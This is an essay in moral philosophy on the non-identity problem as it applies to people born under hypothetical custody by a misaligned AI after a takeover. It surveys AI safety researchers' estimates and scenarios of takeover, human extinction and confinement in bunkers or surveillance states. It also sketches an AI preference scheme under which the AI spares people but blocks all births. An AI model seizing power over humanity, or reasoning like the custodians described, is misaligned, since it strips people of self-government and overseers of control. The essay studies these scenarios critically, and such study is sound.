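# The non-identity problem for human descendants born under AI custody

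## What is AI custody, and what is the non-identity problem?

AI custody is a hypothetical condition in which artificial intelligence holds effectively all power over human affairs, while people continue to live and have children under its control. The non-identity problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about acts that affect both how future people live and which people will exist. Derek Parfit and Gregory Kavka, two of the philosophers who made it widely known in the early 1980s, were concerned with resource policy and procreation. An AI takeover would raise the same problem on a very large scale, because it would change how later generations live and also, by changing who has children with whom and when, which people are born.

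Suppose that a woman born under AI control two centuries from now has a confined but decent life. If the AI had never taken over, she would never have existed, and somebody else would have lived instead. So it is hard to say that the takeover made her worse off, though it is also hard to believe that it was unobjectionable as far as her generation is concerned.

A *takeover* occurs when misaligned AI (AI whose aims depart badly from what its developers intended) gains effectively all power over human affairs. *Custody* follows if humans survive and reproduce under the AI's control and cannot end that control. The *custodian* is the AI, or group of AIs, that controls them. *Existing people* are those already conceived when the takeover happens, and *descendants* are people conceived afterwards who live under custody. The *free future* is the one without a takeover, and its later generations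 are different people from the descendants.

### Why an AI might keep people alive

An AI with no concern for humans would probably not keep them alive. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, gives the standard reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Living things hold energy that an AI could use, and an AI that enclosed the sun to collect its output would freeze the Earth even if it never touched a human body. People who have built one superintelligence might also build another, which could threaten the first. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt also expects people to die if nothing motivates the AI to spare them, most likely as a by-product of industrial growth that boils the oceans or dismantles the biosphere.

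So an AI would need a motive to keep humans in custody. The argument that a weak motive would be enough is based on how few resources custody would take. Greenblatt thinks that keeping flesh-and-blood humans alive would delay the AI's expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually command. In a reply to Soares, Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, put the share at between a billionth and a trillionth. He added that a trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and that human societies readily spend more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a takeover to kill everyone, agrees in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* that a very tiny degree of care would be enough. It is still disputed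 whether an AI would care even that much, and whether it would care about the right thing.

An AI's reason for keeping humans alive might come from training, if some regard for people survives in its preferences. Aliens it meets later could also reward it for having kept humans alive, or it could strike an "acausal" bargain, in which two parties who never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. In a May 2026 comment on Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, the philosopher William MacAskill lists other possible reasons: nostalgia, promises the AI made to win human allies, and a wish to run scientific experiments on people, which would give it no reason to treat them well.

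One reader of Greenblatt's notes sketched an AI whose preferences would produce something like custody. This AI loses 1 unit of value for each living human it kills, and it values a star handed over to humans at 10 units and a star kept for itself at 1,000. It would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people, which is far more than the solar system is worth to it but far less than the reachable universe is. It therefore accepts a delay to spare them, then gives them no more than they need to live. The reader thought this route to survival only about 1% likely, but the sketch shows how an AI could let people live and still keep practically everything. Because the penalty applies only to killing people who are already alive, an AI with that preference and no other could prevent all births without losing anything it values, and there would then be no descendants.

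Greenblatt distinguishes several forms of survival. Preserving the Earth would take the most resources, though he still puts it below a billionth of the total. Keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boil would take less. Keeping them only as uploads, digital emulations of their brains, might take closer to a trillionth. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the end of 2025, gives more detailed scenarios. In one, the AI keeps about a thousand people on a space station forever. In another, it shelters a thousand in a bunker while its expansion overheats the Earth, and their offspring eventually repopulate the planet. It might freeze people and revive them once the Earth has recovered. Or it might take control without bloodshed and run a surveillance state that blocks rival AIs and human expansion into space, while human welfare otherwise rises rapidly.

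These arrangements differ enormously in how good a life they allow, and some would allow more comfortable lives than most people have today. They also differ in whether people can have children. Frozen people have no children until someone revives them, and it is unclear whether an upload can have a child at all, as opposed to a copy. The non-identity problem applies most clearly where ordinary conception continues, whether on the Earth, in the bunker or on the station.

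### How likely survival is

Greenblatt guesses that, if a takeover happens, about 50% of the people now living die in expectation and human extinction is about 25% likely. He bases these figures on three causes of death. Industrial expansion kills everyone in about 15% of cases. An active motive to kill people, or to do something as bad to them, adds about 4%. Where expansion has not already caused extinction, the violence of the takeover has a 5% chance of causing it. In the remaining 75% or so of cases, around 35% of people still die, which brings the expected toll to about half.

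He describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and they should be weighed accordingly. Much depends on whether a small motive is enough. He puts the chance that such a motive exists at 85%, and the chance that it fails anyway at 20%. It could fail because the AI is too impatient to accept even a month's delay, is racing other AIs, or never gets round to such a minor priority.

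The 75% is also not an estimate of how likely custody is. Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct if every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover, so several generations of descendants could live and die in a case he counts as extinction. Humanity could also survive, in his sense, as willing uploads who never have children. An expected toll of 50% does not mean that half of humanity is likely to die. In a comment replying to MacAskill under Hutchinson's post, Linch finds a death rate like 35% implausible given how a takeover would go, and considers rates below 5% or above 95% more likely.

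MacAskill is somewhat more hopeful than Greenblatt. He put the chance that the human species survives past 2100, given that AI has disempowered humanity, above 50% and "maybe" at 80% or more. His estimate and Greenblatt's do not measure quite the same thing, because disempowerment includes both takeover by misaligned AI and cases in which people feel fine about having handed over control.

Yudkowsky and Soares are far less hopeful. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the title question "Not in the way that matters." They hold that an AI's preferences could slightly resemble human ones in a great many ways, most of which would not give humanity even a slightly nice future. Soares had earlier given the example of an AI that cares a little about something rather like humans and might build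 an optimised facsimile of them, which he does not count as letting humans live. But he said he was not highly confident, and allowed that people might end up with a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo.

Informed people thus take the possibility of custody seriously but cannot reliably estimate its probability. The moral question about descendants is conditional on custody happening, so it does not depend on which estimate is correct.

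### Depletion and the non-identity problem

Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) begins with a case that poses no puzzle. A lazy technician fails to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later it leaks, killing and injuring thousands of people. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born whether or not the technician did his job. The victims can therefore say that his negligence made things worse for them, even though they had not yet been conceived at the time.

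The next case is Depletion, in which a community must choose whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. If it depletes them, the quality of life is slightly higher for two centuries and then much lower, though still high enough for life to be well worth living. The choice of policy changes people's daily lives, and so changes who marries whom and when they conceive. A child conceived at a different time would be a different person, and Parfit assumes that after two centuries nobody alive would have existed under both policies. The people who live with the depleted resources are worse off than the people who would have lived under Conservation, but they are not worse off than they themselves would have been, because under Conservation they would never have existed.

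The technician's victims suffered a *comparative harm*, meaning that an act made particular people worse off than those same people would otherwise have been. Most everyday complaints of injury and much of the law concern harms of this kind. In wrongful life actions, some children with serious genetic conditions have sued over medical advice without which they would not have been born. According to *The Nonidentity Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most courts have felt forced to reject these claims because a negligence claim depends on whether the child is worse off than it would otherwise have been. In Depletion, too, nobody in the later generations has suffered a comparative harm.

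Whether this matters depends on what makes an outcome bad. *Person-affecting views* start from the idea that "what is bad must be bad for someone", in Parfit's phrase. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's more careful version, a choice is wrong, and makes one future worse than another, only if it is bad for at least one person who does or will exist in that future. If "bad for" means comparative harm, and the choice hurts nobody else, then Depletion is not wrong. *Impersonal views* rank outcomes by the welfare they contain, whoever has it. The best known, total utilitarianism, ranks them by the sum of everyone's welfare. On that view, Depletion is wrong because the later generations have less welfare than other people would have had in their place.

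Parfit thought there was plainly some objection to Depletion. He asked readers who had once worried about future generations without noticing the point about identity whether they worried less after noticing it. He reported that he did not worry less, but acknowledged that some people he knew did not share this intuition.

The puzzle also depends on the later lives being *worth living*, meaning that their goods outweigh their evils for the people who live them. Parfit applies this test to a life as a whole, so a person may go through terrible years, even years that are not worth living in themselves, and still have a life worth living. Someone born under custody might therefore suffer a good deal from the confinement and still meet the test. If lives are not worth living, it is much easier to say what is wrong with creating them.

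Parfit was writing about resources and medicine, so applying his argument to AI is an inference from his cases. The argument needs adjusting because a takeover would probably be very bad for the people alive when it happens, whereas depletion is slightly better for the people alive when the community chooses it.

### Three futures

An invented example shows who gains and who loses. Each group has ten people, and each number is one person's lifetime welfare, with zero for a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. In the free future, existing people and their descendants all have lives at 80. Under custody, existing people have lives at 50 and their descendants have lives at 30. In the third future, the AI kills everyone. Existing people have lives at 20, because they had some good years before they died, and no one comes later.

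| Group of ten people | Free future | Custody | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people | 80 each | 50 each | 20 each |
| Later people of the free future | 80 each | never exist | never exist |
| Descendants | never exist | 30 each | never exist |
| Total welfare | 1,600 | 800 | 200 |

The numbers are far more exact than any real measurement could be, and Parfit asks only for rough comparisons between lives. The groups are also equal in size only for simplicity. Any likely free future would have far more people than the thousand on a space station, and choosing between futures of different sizes raises difficulties that the table leaves out.

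A score of zero means that a person's life is neutral, whereas "never exist" means that there is no life to score. Philosophers disagree about whether causing someone to exist can benefit that person, and Parfit works through both answers. If it can, the takeover benefits the descendants, whose welfare is 30. If it cannot, the takeover does not benefit them. Either way, it does not make them worse off than they would have been.

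An impersonal view easily ranks the outcomes in the table, since 1,600 is more than 800 and 800 is more than 200. But it runs into difficulty in a similar case. If the custodian bred 1,200 descendants, each with a life at 1, barely worth living, total welfare under custody would be 1,700, and total utilitarianism would rank this crowded custody above the free future. Parfit called the general form of this result the repugnant conclusion, and it is the main reason philosophers hesitate to settle the non-identity problem by adding up welfare.

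Two comparisons are easy to confuse. To judge whether the *takeover* was wrong, we compare custody with the free future. Each existing person then loses 30, which is a plain comparative harm. The table shows no loss to any later person, because the ten people who live at 30 under custody are different people from the ten who would have lived at 80 in the free future. To judge whether a custodian already in power did wrong by *keeping humans alive and letting them have children*, we may instead have to compare custody with extinction. Each existing person then gains 30, and the descendants get decent lives in a future that would otherwise have had no later people.

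Parfit describes two cases with the same contrast. In the first, a fourteen-year-old girl has a child and gives him a poor start in life, though she could have waited and given a different child a better one. In the second, a girl of the same age also has a child and gives him a poor start, but an illness will make her sterile within a year, so her only alternative is never to have a child. Both boys have lives worth living, and the two choices affect them in the same way. Because the girls had different alternatives, Parfit thinks the first is open to criticism and the second is not, so long as her choice is not worse for other people.

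Custody resembles the sick girl's choice only when extinction was the sole alternative. An AI that seized power and then spared humanity could have left people free instead of taking over. Saying that the lives of humanity's descendants are better than an empty Earth answers someone who thinks the AI should have killed everyone, but not someone who thinks it should never have taken over. The hard part for the second person is explaining what the descendants, at 30 each, have to do with the objection.

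## Would the descendants have been born without the takeover?

If the woman born under custody two centuries from now would also have existed without the takeover, she can complain that custody made her worse off. Whether she would have existed depends partly on when her ancestors conceived their children and partly on what makes her the person she is.

The argument that they would not have been born starts with reproduction. A person grows from one egg and one sperm, neither cell lives for long, and enormous numbers of sperm compete. A couple who conceive a month later will almost certainly do so from a different egg and sperm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even a split-second delay would very probably let a different sperm through. The child they then have is roughly like a sibling of the one they would otherwise have had.

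Some philosophers make a stronger claim, that a person could not possibly have come from other cells. *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy*, a paper that argues against this claim, quotes the logician Saul Kripke's statement that Queen Elizabeth might have become a pauper, but nobody born of different parents could have been her. The non-identity problem does not require a claim this strong. Parfit considers a rival view, on which you could have grown from different cells if the resulting child or life was enough like yours. On this view, if Plato's parents had stayed childless and another Greek couple's child had written *The Republic*, that child would have been Plato. But people who hold this view still admit that such things do not in fact happen. If your mother had conceived a month later, she would have had some other child with some other life. The premise about custody is also a claim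 about what *would* have happened without the takeover, so it can be true even if Kripke is wrong about what is possible.

### How fast the population changes

Parfit remarks that a miners' strike in 1974 changed the timing of thousands of conceptions by making British television close down an hour early. The effect of a policy like Depletion grows "like ripples in a pool" over the two centuries he considers.

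A takeover would quickly change which people are born. A violent one would kill or separate couples, and even a bloodless one would change when couples conceive, if only by keeping them up late talking, and make many reconsider having children. Suppose, generously, that one in ten of the first generation conceived afterwards would also have been born in the free future. A child of the next generation can exist in both futures only if both its parents do. If people pair up at random, that holds for one child in a hundred. In the third generation it holds for one in ten thousand, and in the fourth for one in a hundred million, or about 80 people in a population of eight billion. These figures are upper limits, because the parents must also meet in both futures and conceive from the same egg and sperm.

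Real people do not pair up at random, so an isolated island that heard nothing of the takeover might go on having the same children for some years. A couple who conceive an hour after the takeover, before the news reaches them, may well have the same child they would have had without it. The premise that the descendants would not have been born without the takeover is therefore false of a few early ones, and the takeover can make them worse off like anyone else. It is hard to see how there could be any exceptions two centuries later.

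### People in the womb and in the freezer

Children in the womb at the time of the takeover would be born under custody, but most of them would have been born anyway. They are existing people, and custody can harm them in the ordinary sense of making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. With about 130 million births a year worldwide and about 38 weeks from conception to birth, some 95 million babies who will later be born are in the womb on any given day, though a takeover that killed many pregnant women would leave fewer.

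The answer can differ between siblings. A girl conceived before the takeover and born six months after it can say that she would otherwise have been free. Her brother, conceived a year after the takeover, cannot, though they grow up in the same house under the same rules. Parfit imagined two medical programmes that differ in the same way. One treats pregnant women for a condition that would handicap the child they are carrying, and the other advises women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving. Each would prevent a thousand handicaps a year. Children born handicapped because the government cancelled the first programme can say that they would otherwise have been healthy, but those born handicapped because it cancelled the second cannot, since their parents would have had different children. Parfit was still inclined to judge the two programmes equally worthwhile.

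The figure of 95 million is based on the assumption that identity is settled at conception, which some philosophers deny. Jeff McMahan, in *It Might Have Been!*, holds that we begin to exist only when the fetus becomes capable of consciousness. On such views, an injury in the womb might determine which person later comes into existence, so the non-identity problem, or something very like it, could arise after conception, as Rabenberg (2021) argues in *Prenatal Injury and the Nonidentity Problem*. Bruce Blackshaw takes this as a reason to prefer accounts that fix identity at conception. The dispute probably makes little difference to the count. McMahan allows that a major injury to an embryo could change who comes into existence, but a mother's fright or a few weeks of short rations would hardly be a major injury.

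McMahan also gives a reason to doubt that these children could complain of much. Someone injured before birth may grow up to have a husband, a child and a career that she would not have had if uninjured. She can admit that the uninjured life would have been better for her and still rationally be glad of the one she has. A girl in the womb at the takeover might be in this position if custody were comfortable and only offered her less than freedom would have. If custody caused her pain, she would have a clearer complaint, because she would have an interest in avoiding suffering whatever life she led.

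The date of conception is only a rough test of who is exempt from the non-identity problem. Exemption depends on whether the same embryo would have grown up without the takeover. If a clinic would have implanted a frozen embryo next spring whatever happened, the child would have existed in both futures. But if the parents would have let the clinic discard the embryo, and the custodian implants it decades later to rebuild a population, that child's existence depends on the takeover as completely as that of someone conceived a century after it. The same is true of a child whose mother would have ended the pregnancy if the takeover had not prevented her.

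### Losing control without a takeover

People might also lose power without any AI seizing it. AI could displace them from work, then from government and culture, because it was cheaper or better at each, until they could no longer affect how they lived. The result might look much like custody, but no single date would separate people who already existed from their descendants.

In a gradual decline, the non-identity problem arises separately for each step. McMahan points out that an interest may depend for its existence on one act but not on another, and the same is true of people. Take a man born in 2060, halfway through the decline. He would not have existed if parliament had rejected a law of 2040 that let AI run companies. But he is already an adult when a law of 2080 abolishes elections, so that law can make him worse off. Each generation can therefore complain of comparative harm from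 the steps taken after its conception, but hardly ever from the earlier ones. People conceived after the last step have no such complaint about the decline.

Who is born would also change much faster than who holds power. A small step, such as automating one country's tax office, shifts enough working hours to alter who is born everywhere within a few generations, though it barely affects who is in control. The existence of a woman born in 2200 would depend on thousands of such steps, as well as on the strikes and rail timetables of the period.

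The same complication arises in a milder form if the takeover is sudden. The 95 million already in the womb would have existed even if the AI had not seized power. Many of them would not have existed if its developers had never built it, because its release had been changing their parents' daily lives for months or years before conception. Such a child could therefore have a comparative complaint against the AI but not against the company that made it.

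### Could she have had different parents?

*An Identity Crisis in Philosophy* argues that nobody has properly defended the claim that a person could not have had other parents. In one of its cases, a doctor moves the genetic material of one sperm into the emptied shell of another before fertilisation. Intuitively the embryo is the same one, so the particular sperm cell cannot be essential. Its particular DNA does not seem essential either, since swapping an inactive chromosome for an exact copy also seems to leave the embryo the same. Saying that a thing's causal origin fixes its identity does not help, because in some fertility treatment a syringe is part of that origin, and nobody thinks a different syringe would have produced a different child.

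These are good objections to Kripke, but they do not show that the woman under custody would have been born without the takeover. Each case changes one small thing and leaves an almost identical embryo. In the free future her great-grandparents never met, and no embryo there resembles hers more closely than a stranger's would. The paper also imagines vast stores of frozen sperm and eggs from which the same embryos might arise in two very different futures. It grants that this is improbable but argues that a bare possibility is enough to refute the claim about parents, which has to be a necessary truth. The problem about custody does not need a necessary truth. Refuting its premise would require showing that she *would* have been born in the free future, and the paper concedes that it has not shown even the general claim about parents to be false.

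Wrigley, in *Harm To Future Persons*, argues that the non-identity problem depends on a particular theory of possibility and identity. His alternative draws on David Lewis's counterpart theory, on which a statement about how your life might have gone is true because of someone in another possible world who is suitably similar to you. If similarity of role counts for more than genes, somebody in the free future might be the woman's counterpart. Wrigley's approach would then need a principled way of picking out that person. This is manageable for "the couple's first child" but much harder after two centuries, when the families have nothing in common, and harder still if a thousand people live in custody and billions live in the free future.

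According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shamik Dasgupta objects that the word "person" covers many overlapping entities. The entity that would not have existed under another choice need not be the one whose interests matter morally, so the non-identity argument may rely on an ambiguity. For this objection to apply to custody, some entity would have to both matter morally and exist in the free future. It would also have to be the woman herself in a sense we care about, rather than something like her nation or her family line. The encyclopedia's general objection to such proposals is that one can always construct a theory on which you would have existed with a different mother and a different genome, but it is unclear why anyone should accept it.

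### The odds before the takeover

Melinda Roberts, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the non-identity problem, accepts the facts about eggs and sperm but objects to the inference drawn from them. She uses Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who take $50,000 to conceive a child who will be a rich man's slave. The child, Harry, would very probably not have existed if they had refused. But they could physically have refused and still conceived at the same moment in the same way, and Harry would then have been free. That outcome would have been extremely unlikely, but Roberts replies that, just before the couple chose, Harry's birth under the contract was also extremely unlikely.

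In the worked example, the woman under custody has a welfare of 30, and people in the free future have 80. Suppose that just before the takeover, her chance of being born was one in a trillion with or without it. If non-existence counts as zero, her expected welfare was 30 trillionths with the takeover and 80 trillionths without it, so the takeover was the worse prospect for her.

The point about the odds is right, but it does not obviously show that she is worse off. Suppose someone swaps your lottery ticket, which has a prize of 80, for one with equally long odds and a prize of 30, and the new ticket wins. The swap gave you a worse prospect, but it almost certainly left you 30 better off than you would have been. Roberts therefore has to show that harm depends on someone's prospects, or on how well off she *could* have been, and not on how well off she *would* have been. Roberts has some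 support, since the "would have been" test fails in other cases. If one gunman shoots a man whom a second was about to shoot, the victim is no worse off than he would have been, but the first gunman has surely harmed him.

Harry needed only one conception to go the same way. A woman conceived under AI custody 200 years after the takeover would need about 255 conceptions to go the same way had the takeover not happened, assuming 25 years to a generation and counting her own conception and those of her ancestors back to the takeover. This is physically possible, but it is hard to call it an alternative that was open to anyone.

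A descendant's odds of being born may also differ between the two futures. Suppose the AI has already chosen a thousand people for a space station, including a man from Lima and a woman from Lagos who would otherwise never have met. A daughter of theirs is far more likely to be born with the takeover than without it. If her welfare would be 30 on the station and 80 in the free future, the free future is the better prospect for her only if her chance of being born there is more than three-eighths of her chance on the station, and it is far lower than that. Roberts's argument is strongest when custody covers the whole Earth and the descendants are so remote that not even the AI could guess who they will be.

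### Dependence and gratitude

If the woman would not have existed without the takeover, the custodian might tell her to be grateful for it. But people's existence depends in this way on almost everything that happened before they were conceived. The children who exist because the miners' strike changed when their parents conceived owe the miners no thanks. If being brought into existence is not a benefit, the woman gained nothing from the takeover by coming to exist. Even if it is a benefit, the strike gave it to thousands of people too, and it still seems odd to thank the miners, who were not trying to give anybody a life.

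Parfit describes a drunk driver whose victim loses a leg, escapes conscription because of it, and so survives a war that would have killed him. The driver is still to blame. He could not have known about the war, but an AI custodian may know that the descendants would not otherwise exist. Parfit thinks such knowledge is relevant to blame. However, an AI could know this without having acted for the descendants' sake, and one that seized power two centuries earlier could hardly have had this particular woman in mind.

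A woman born under custody may still be glad to be alive. McMahan describes a philosopher who is turned down for a better job, takes a worse one, and has a child with a colleague she meets there. She becomes glad that her life went as it did, though she was right to want the better job and still sees that it would have given her a better life. McMahan is comparing two possible lives of one person, and the woman born under custody has no other possible life to compare with hers. But she too can be glad that she and her children exist and still think that the AI should have left people free.

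## Do narrow person-affecting views find custody harmless to later generations?

*Narrow person-affecting views* in population ethics permit creating a person with a good life instead of a different person with a better one. If a woman born under custody believes the AI should have left people free, nothing about her own life supports that belief on these views. They seem to imply that the takeover did not harm later generations. They may also imply the stronger claim that the confinement of those generations gives us no reason to prefer the free future.

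### The argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Boonin builds his version of the non-identity argument around a woman called Wilma. If she conceives now, she will have a blind daughter, Pebbles, whose life will be worth living. If she first takes a pill every day for two months, she will have a different child, Rocks, who can see. She conceives now. Boonin derives what he calls the Implausible Conclusion, that Wilma does nothing wrong, from five premises, which Molly Gardner quotes in her review of his *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*. The first part of an argument about custody can follow Boonin's closely.

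1. Without the takeover, the descendants would never have existed.
2. The descendants' lives are worth living.
3. A life worth living is not worse for the person who lives it than never existing.
4. An act harms someone only if it makes that person worse off than he or she would otherwise have been.
5. So the takeover harms no descendant.

If the four premises are true, the conclusion follows. The first premise is false for a few people conceived soon after the takeover, but it is hard to dispute for later generations.

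So far the argument is only about harm. Someone could accept it and still prefer the free future because people there have a welfare level of 80, while the descendants have a level of 30. Two more steps rule out this reason for preferring it.

6. One outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone.
7. So the descendants' condition does not make custody worse than the free future, and gives no reason to prefer the free future.

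Philosophers call the sixth step the *person-affecting restriction*. It does not lead to the seventh by itself, because the free future might be better for the people who would have lived in it. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Elliott Thornley therefore pairs the restriction with a claim he calls Existence Anticomparativism, that existing cannot be better for a person than not existing. Together they imply that creating someone with a wonderful life is no better than creating someone else with a barely good life.

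### What happens to the descendants' 30

A narrow view ranks the three futures in the worked example by the welfare of existing people alone, which is 80 in the free future, 50 under custody and 20 in extinction. It therefore ranks the free future first and extinction last. The descendants' welfare of 30 doesn't count against custody in the comparison with freedom, or for it in the comparison with extinction, so the ranking would be the same if their welfare were 1 or 79.

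For a total utilitarian, by contrast, the free future exceeds custody by 800 points, 500 of which come from the difference between the two later generations. Custody exceeds extinction by 600 points, 300 of which come from the descendants.

A narrow view gives the descendants' welfare no weight for or against the takeover. A custodian that uses this view to dismiss their confinement therefore cannot count their happiness as compensation for the suffering of the people who lived through the takeover. It would also need a different view to cite its contented population as a reason for having spared humanity.

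The neutrality is harder to accept if existing people do well. Suppose the takeover is gentle and leaves existing people with a welfare of 81 instead of 80, because the AI cures some diseases, but the AI then runs things so badly that later generations have a welfare of only 1. The takeover is slightly better for everyone alive at the time and, on a narrow view, worse for nobody. A narrow view would therefore favour it if welfare were all that mattered. This is Parfit's case of resource depletion with a much larger fall in welfare, and most people who reject narrow views do so because of cases like this.

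### Can existing be better for someone than never existing?

There is a simple argument that existing cannot be better for the woman than never existing. If it were, never existing would have been worse for her, but if she had never existed, there would have been no one for it to be worse for. But it seems natural to think that a person whose whole life is agony would have been better off never being born, and that makes sense only if existence can be compared with non-existence. Roberts's calculation of a descendant's prospects, which counts non-existence as zero, also depends on such a comparison.

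If existing and never existing can't be compared in either direction, the premise that a life worth living is not worse than never existing is trivially true, because no life is worse than never existing. The argument then doesn't need the premise that the descendants' lives are worth living, and it would imply that a takeover leading to lives of torment is as harmless to the descendants as one leading to decent lives. As Thornley words it, the view is only that existing can't be *better* for someone than never existing, so existing could still be worse.

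Suppose instead that the comparison is possible, so that the takeover benefits the descendants. By the same reasoning, the free future would have benefited its own later people, and by more, since they would have lived at 80. The free future is therefore better for someone, so the person-affecting restriction as stated above no longer prevents us from calling it the better outcome. We can still conclude that the takeover does not harm the descendants, but we can no longer conclude that their condition gives no reason to prefer the free future.

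A narrow theorist can recover the stronger conclusion by adopting the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's more careful wording, which counts only people who do or will exist *in the worse future*. The people who would have lived free never exist under custody, so what they miss cannot make custody worse. This holds whether or not we can compare existence with non-existence. However, someone who thinks existing at 80 is better for a person than never existing may reasonably ask why that should count for nothing when we choose between the two futures, and wide person-affecting views start from that question.

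### From harmless to permissible

Boonin needs three further premises to get from "Wilma does not harm Pebbles" to "Wilma does nothing wrong". Wilma must not harm anyone else, an act that harms no one must wrong no one, and an act that wrongs no one must not be wrong. A takeover does not satisfy the first premise, because it makes existing people worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about slavery in the United States and the Holocaust. People conceived afterwards may be unable to say that these events made them worse off, but the events had victims at the time, so a person-affecting view can condemn them. It is difficult, on such a view, to explain why anyone would owe reparations to people born later.

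The other two premises can also be disputed. An act might violate someone's rights, or treat her unfairly, without making her worse off. *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* points out, in discussing Boonin's view, that act-consequentialists deny that a wrong act must wrong somebody. They judge an act by whether the agent could have brought about a better outcome.

Boonin (2019) allows an exception in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, a reply to critics. He finds it plausible that we act wrongly if we let something of great value be destroyed when we could easily prevent it, and that the human species has great value. Failing to prevent human extinction could then be wrong even if it wronged no one. He thinks this exception does not apply to Wilma, because she destroys nothing by having Pebbles instead of Rocks.

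Unlike Wilma's choice, a takeover would end human self-government and probably many institutions and ways of life. If any of these has great value in itself, someone who agrees with Boonin about Wilma could still condemn the AI for destroying it. This objection would not depend on how well the descendants live, so it would be equally strong whether their welfare level was 79 or 30.

Gardner also distinguishes between an act's being wrong and there being some moral reason against it. If you break a promise to meet a friend for lunch to save a drowning child, you do nothing wrong. But you still had a reason to keep the promise, which is why you might apologise afterwards, and why breaking it to shop online would have been wrong. Gardner thinks reasoning like Boonin's would also show that Wilma has no *reason* to wait, and finds this even less plausible than the conclusion that she does nothing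 wrong.

For custody, the distinction separates a modest claim from a radical one. The modest claim is that the descendants' condition would not by itself make the takeover wrong. Someone could accept this and still think that the difference between 30 and 80 gives some reason, perhaps a strong one, to prevent a takeover. The radical claim is that the difference gives no reason at all, so people deciding how much to spend on preventing a takeover should ignore it.

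Both claims are about the takeover, not what the custodian does later. Tomlin (2022) argues in *The Impure Non-Identity Problem* that a set of acts can be worse for no one even though each act in it is worse for someone. A custodian's treatment of people who already exist therefore needs judging on its own.

### Heyd, Boonin and the feeling that something is wrong

Some philosophers accept that choices like Wilma's are not wrong. David Heyd goes furthest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that we cannot meaningfully compare how a person fares if she exists with how she fares if she never exists, so creating someone cannot harm her, however bad her life is. He places such choices in a separate category, the "genethical", in which acts are neither permissible nor wrong.

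Some of Heyd's remarks suggest an even more sweeping position, that people have no moral claim on a choice made while the chooser still controls whether they will exist, even if the chooser could have given the same people better lives. A custodian that licenses every birth on a space station has this control. Suppose it decides, before licensing a conception, whether the child will grow up in a cabin with a window, which would make her life better. On this reading of Heyd, the custodian could deny her the window without harming her, provided that it decided while it could still forbid the birth. This is very hard to believe, and the non-identity problem doesn't support it, because the same child would exist with or without the window.

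Heyd points out that a choice affecting people whose existence depends on it often affects others too. If someone buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child, the glass may injure a neighbour's child who would have existed anyway. Heyd could likewise condemn an AI takeover for what it does to existing people, but he could not count the descendants born under custody among its victims.

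Boonin's position is more limited. He stays neutral on whether existence and non-existence are comparable, and applies his conclusion only to lives that are not worse than no life at all. He argues for it mainly by elimination. He examines attempts to reject each of the five premises, judges that they all fail, and decides that accepting the conclusion is less objectionable than any alternative.

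He also tries to explain why the conclusion seems wrong. Usually, when one person's act leaves another badly off, it has made her worse off than she would otherwise have been. In non-identity cases it has not, but we find this hard to keep in mind, so we react to Pebbles as though Wilma had blinded her.

This explanation is, if anything, more tempting for custody than for Wilma. Nearly every captive we have heard of was once free, so when we picture a woman whom an AI forbids to leave a bunker, we naturally imagine that somebody put her there, although she has never been anywhere else. Some of our indignation on her behalf may well be about what happened to her great-great-grandparents, who did lose their freedom.

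The judgment that depletion is wrong probably does not rest entirely on mistaking different people for the same people made worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Boonin that philosophers who have read Parfit keep the distinction clearly in mind and still think depletion is wrong. The worked example lists the descendants and the later people of the free future on separate lines, so it is clear that the descendants did not fall from 80 to 30, and a future with people at 80 still looks preferable. The encyclopedia also finds it implausible that an act should get a "moral pass" whenever it changes when people conceive. If it did, the AI could strengthen its case by disrupting human life more thoroughly.

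Experiments with non-philosophers have had mixed results. In *No Harm Done?*, Kopec and Bruner adapted the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share, to mimic choices that affect who exists. Players seemed to behave more selfishly when making such choices. In *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota combined dictator games with short written scenarios. Participants' choices fitted the view that moral responsibility does not depend on who is affected. Neither result settles much here, because no game of this kind can really create anyone, and people who act selfishly do not always think they are entitled to.

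Boonin offers another argument to make his conclusion easier to accept. He argues that having a blind child is not immoral if the only alternative is no child, and that having no child is not immoral if the only alternative is a sighted child. Given a suitable principle linking the two comparisons, having a blind child instead of a sighted one is not immoral either. Gardner objects that the argument is much weaker when restated in terms of reasons. Many people think there is some reason against conceiving a blind child even if the alternative is no child, though the child's worthwhile life outweighs it. That reason would remain when the alternative is a sighted child, and would then be harder to outweigh.

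The argument is also harder to apply to a whole population. Having no child would correspond to having no later generations, so one premise would be that it is not immoral to let humanity die out when it could have had free descendants. Boonin is inclined to reject that premise because he thinks failing to prevent extinction can be wrong.

Boonin is less sure about lives that are only just worth living. His argument seems to cover them too, but he admits that his attempts to make the conclusion acceptable may not work there, and he would welcome a reason to treat such cases differently. He suggests comparing them to kidney donation. You need not donate a kidney at all, and if you do, you may give it to a blind person instead of a sighted person whose life would be considerably better. But it may well be wrong to give it to a stranger whose life is barely worth living when you could, with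 almost no extra burden, give it to someone who would gain far more. If this carries over to creating people, one could accept Boonin's verdict on custody at a welfare level of 30 and reject it at a level of 1. Anyone who did so would have to explain where between the two the verdict changes, and why a difference in welfare that doesn't matter at 30 matters at lower levels.

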